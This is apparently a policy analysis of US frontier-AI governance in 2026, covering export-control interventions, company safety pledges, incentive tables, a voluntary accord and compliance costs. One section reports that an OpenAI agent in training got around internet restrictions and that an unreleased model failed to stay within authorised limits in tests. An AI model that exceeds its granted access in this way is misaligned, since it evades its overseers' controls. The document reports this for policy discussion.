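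ARI claims that the administration has created a de facto licensing scheme. The June order seems to contradict this, since it says that nothing in its testing programme authorises a mandatory licence. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of these and "future models".

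Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. According to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed to the request, but said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default. In July two people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

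The government forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to limit the release of a third. These cases do not show that every frontier model needs permission. Applicants for an ordinary licence can read its conditions, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, noted in October that the administration had not published its framework, which left it unclear which models were covered.

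Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Engadget that an opaque procedure could let an administration block a model for political reasons while citing security. The administration had already punished Anthropic in a different dispute. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow it to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, one court permanently blocked a key designation, but an appeals court upheld another. Nothing shows that the export order was a reprisal, but outsiders cannot easily rule that out without published criteria.

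The threat of such orders also makes it harder to judge whether promises work. If a company knows that the government can take its best model off the market, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if left alone.

### How well companies have kept their word

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model with "Critical" capabilities during development as well as before release. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

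In September an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

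OpenAI has not published how much the pauses cost. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a quarter on compute, about what Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic. Leaving a tenth of that capacity idle for two weeks would waste about $150 million, though the loss would be smaller if the company found other work for some of the machines.

These are real sacrifices, and the August restrictions fit what OpenAI had promised in its framework. But the restrictions came after its models had broken into Hugging Face. They show that a company may stop once a danger is public and embarrassing, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop before then.

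Anthropic's record is also mixed. In an earlier policy, it promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped that pledge from the February 2026 version and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yet in April it limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

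ARI claims more broadly that in the past two years all three leading companies have "walked back or worked around" their safety promises. It does not name the companies or describe the cases, but it presumably means Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The claim is clearly true of Anthropic.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI worked around its own requirement.

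The case against Google is weaker. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety information until weeks later, and 60 British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Publishing a report late is a much smaller lapse than giving up a promise to pause.

ARI adds that no external standard stopped the developers. California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy, but it lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes and explains the change. A law therefore improves on a promise only if it includes some requirements that the company cannot rewrite.

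### Why a careful company can lose business

Anthropic's condition about having a lead reflects a problem that good intentions may not solve. Suppose, with invented figures, that two similar companies each make $500 million a year before safety costs. Being careful costs a company $100 million. If only one is careful, it releases its models later and loses $150 million of business to the other. Each careless company also adds $80 million to the losses that both can expect from a disaster, since customers would turn against the whole industry. The yearly profits, in millions of dollars, are:

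| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 400, B 400 | A 170, B 570 |
| A is careless | A 570, B 170 | A 340, B 340 |

If B is careful, A earns $570 million by being careless and $400 million by being careful. If B is careless, A earns $340 million by being careless and $170 million by being careful. Either way, carelessness brings A an extra $170 million. B's position is the same, so both become careless and earn $340 million each, although each would earn $400 million if both were careful. The table leaves out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

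A company with a large lead would lose less by being careful. If it could delay a release without losing customers, being careful would cost it $100 million and save it $80 million, a net loss of $20 million. Anthropic's new policy in effect limits its promise to pause to times when pausing is cheap.

Reputation changes the result if customers' reaction to carelessness would cost a company more than $170 million a year. Customers can react only to carelessness they can see. Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, so customers may reward a company that takes a costly stand. But that dispute was in the news for months, and customers have no way of noticing a skipped test. Outside audits would help if companies published the results, which the four commitments do not require.

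Insurance would have the same effect if a careless company had to pay at least $170 million more for its cover. Smaller penalties can also add up, so a company would do better to be careful if carelessness meant losing $100 million in contracts and paying $80 million more for insurance. But insurers would struggle to set such a premium, and companies don't have to buy the cover.

The companies might also cooperate because they compete year after year. If A becomes careless and B responds by doing the same, A gains $170 million in the first year and then loses $60 million in each later year. The losses take almost three years to cancel the gain. Those losses would not deter a company that thinks the next two years will decide who leads the industry, and B can respond only if it finds out what A has done.

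A legal duty on both companies would work if the penalty were large enough. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly change the figures in the table. A fine of $450 million, which the EU could impose on the invented laboratory Alder, would outweigh a gain of $170 million if the chance of being caught were above 38 per cent. Rivals who agree among themselves to delay their products may also break antitrust law, a problem that a legal duty avoids.

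### The Cato Institute's case for the accord

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended the four commitments in October 2026. It argues that flexible rules suit a fast-changing technology, and that companies and their auditors can correct a faulty process before it harms anyone. Companies choose their own auditors, so no government office has to license them. If something goes wrong, the audits will help a court decide whether the company was reckless or had an unforeseeable accident.

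It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, could punish a company that breaks a public promise. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, including statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. If Alder announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when it had not hired one, the FTC would have a simple case.

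The case would be harder if Alder hired an auditor who asked easy questions. The FTC would have to show that Alder's controls were not "robust", a word the accord does not define. The agency also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook paid nothing when it settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. The threat of such fines might deter a company from deceiving the public a second time, but it would not help patients if the first deception led to an attack on their hospital. Alder could also announce that it was leaving the accord, after which its promises would no longer apply.

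The Cato Institute itself lists other gaps in the accord. A new laboratory that had not signed would have no duty to follow the commitments, unless courts came to treat them as the industry's standard of reasonable care. Smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually govern them. The accord also does not settle which agency judges compliance, whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, or whether the penalty would be a fine or an export ban.

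The strongest objection in the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* concerns the government's own conduct. The paper reports that Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House task force on AI, has said the administration would probably use export controls again against a company that did not cooperate. It describes a risk of jawboning, in which officials use threats to obtain agreements that look voluntary. An administration could also use the same powers against a model it considered "too woke", which would raise free-speech problems.

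These objections support a statute, although the Cato Institute prefers light regulation. A company that signs a voluntary accord under threat has a duty in practice but no clear limit on what officials may demand. Congress could set that limit by specifying what a model must do to pass, which agency decides and how a company can appeal. Anthropic now supports something similar. In an October letter to Governor Newsom, it said the government should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models*. A judge would then have to hear the company's side.

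### Compliance costs and new companies

No frontier developer appears to have published what it spends to comply with SB 53 or the EU's code of practice. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what frontier development costs, while others warn that the duties will cripple the industry, but both claims are predictions. Measured compliance costs come mostly from other kinds of regulation.

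Rules with fixed costs may weigh most on small companies. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required stricter audits. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that, among companies that had carried out the new audits, those worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for those worth more than $1 billion.

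Regulation can also reduce the number of newcomers. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied the Google Play store before and after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. They found that about a third of the apps left and that new ones appeared half as often. Some of those apps may have been no loss to users, but others would probably have become popular.

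Neither figure transfers directly to frontier AI, because the privacy law applied to almost every app with European users, while frontier laws apply to a handful of companies that already spend heavily. Suppose testing, audits and reports cost $20 million a year, again an invented figure. A company spending $10 billion a quarter on compute would add about 0.05 per cent to its yearly compute bill. The same $20 million would be 0.13 per cent of Alder's $15 billion revenue, but half the revenue of Birch, the invented newcomer with $40 million.

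California and New York spare Birch most of this cost by reserving the heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that crosses that line takes on the cost all at once, at 4 per cent of revenue in this example. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, compares such requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. The size of the barrier depends on the revenue threshold and on who pays for the audit. Government testing at public expense would remove much of it. Khan thinks this could also be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry for about five laboratories.

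Delays may cost developers more than paperwork does. The export order kept Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks, and neither Anthropic nor the government has published an estimate of the business lost. The order was an unplanned intervention under a supposedly voluntary system. A statute with a fixed review period could cause shorter delays, or at least ones that companies could plan for.

### Who writes the rules

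Khan analyzes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, in which the company says the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". Companies have an honest reason to want a law, since it would stop careless rivals from taking their customers, but they also have an interest in shaping its terms.

OpenAI's framework would require the government to test every frontier model before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. It could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Each developer would also decide what to leave out of its public reports for security reasons or to protect trade secrets. Khan warns that an agency which keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical expertise.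 She would require the agency to consult the public and give reasons for each change, as American agencies normally must when they write binding rules. She also wants developers to file complete reports with a regulator, so that the regulator can check what they left out of the public versions.

These are sensible precautions against capture, but nobody has measured how much capture frontier laws cause. A voluntary system doesn't avoid it either. Industry pressure helped cut the review period in the June order from 90 days to 30, and the order gives AI companies considerable influence over which models it covers. The six companies that signed the accord will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. They don't have to publish drafts or consider comments from small companies, hospitals and anyone else, as an agency drafting a binding rule normally would.

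### Work moving abroad

The claim that strict duties would drive AI research abroad is also mostly a prediction. No frontier developer is known to have moved its research out of California because of SB 53, though the law has been in force for less than a year. Companies have more often responded to regulation by keeping a product out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new version of its Llama model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation there.

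American controls on encryption are a clearer example of work moving abroad. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) recounts how a student, Daniel Bernstein, successfully challenged the rules as a limit on free speech, and how the Clinton administration loosened them in 1996. Some restrictions remained, so in 1999 the American company RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption abroad.

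The encryption controls applied to products made in the United States, so RSA could avoid them by moving abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in Europe, wherever they were trained, so a company that moved its laboratory to Singapore would keep the same duties unless it also gave up its European customers. If Congress attached duties to sales in the United States, few large developers could afford to give up those sales to escape them. The export order of June 2026 worked more like the old encryption rules, because it restricted an American company's service to foreigners but didn't restrict its foreign competitors.

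Rules based on sales work less well against open-weight models. A Chinese developer can publish a model without selling anything in the United States, and an American criminal can download it the same day. If strict duties slowed American companies while foreign ones kept publishing, the public would benefit less from the months when only the leading developers' models have the most dangerous abilities. In July 2026, AISI estimated that lead at four to seven months for cyber tasks. A 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of it, unless defenders could use the model during the review, as the clearinghouse is meant to allow.
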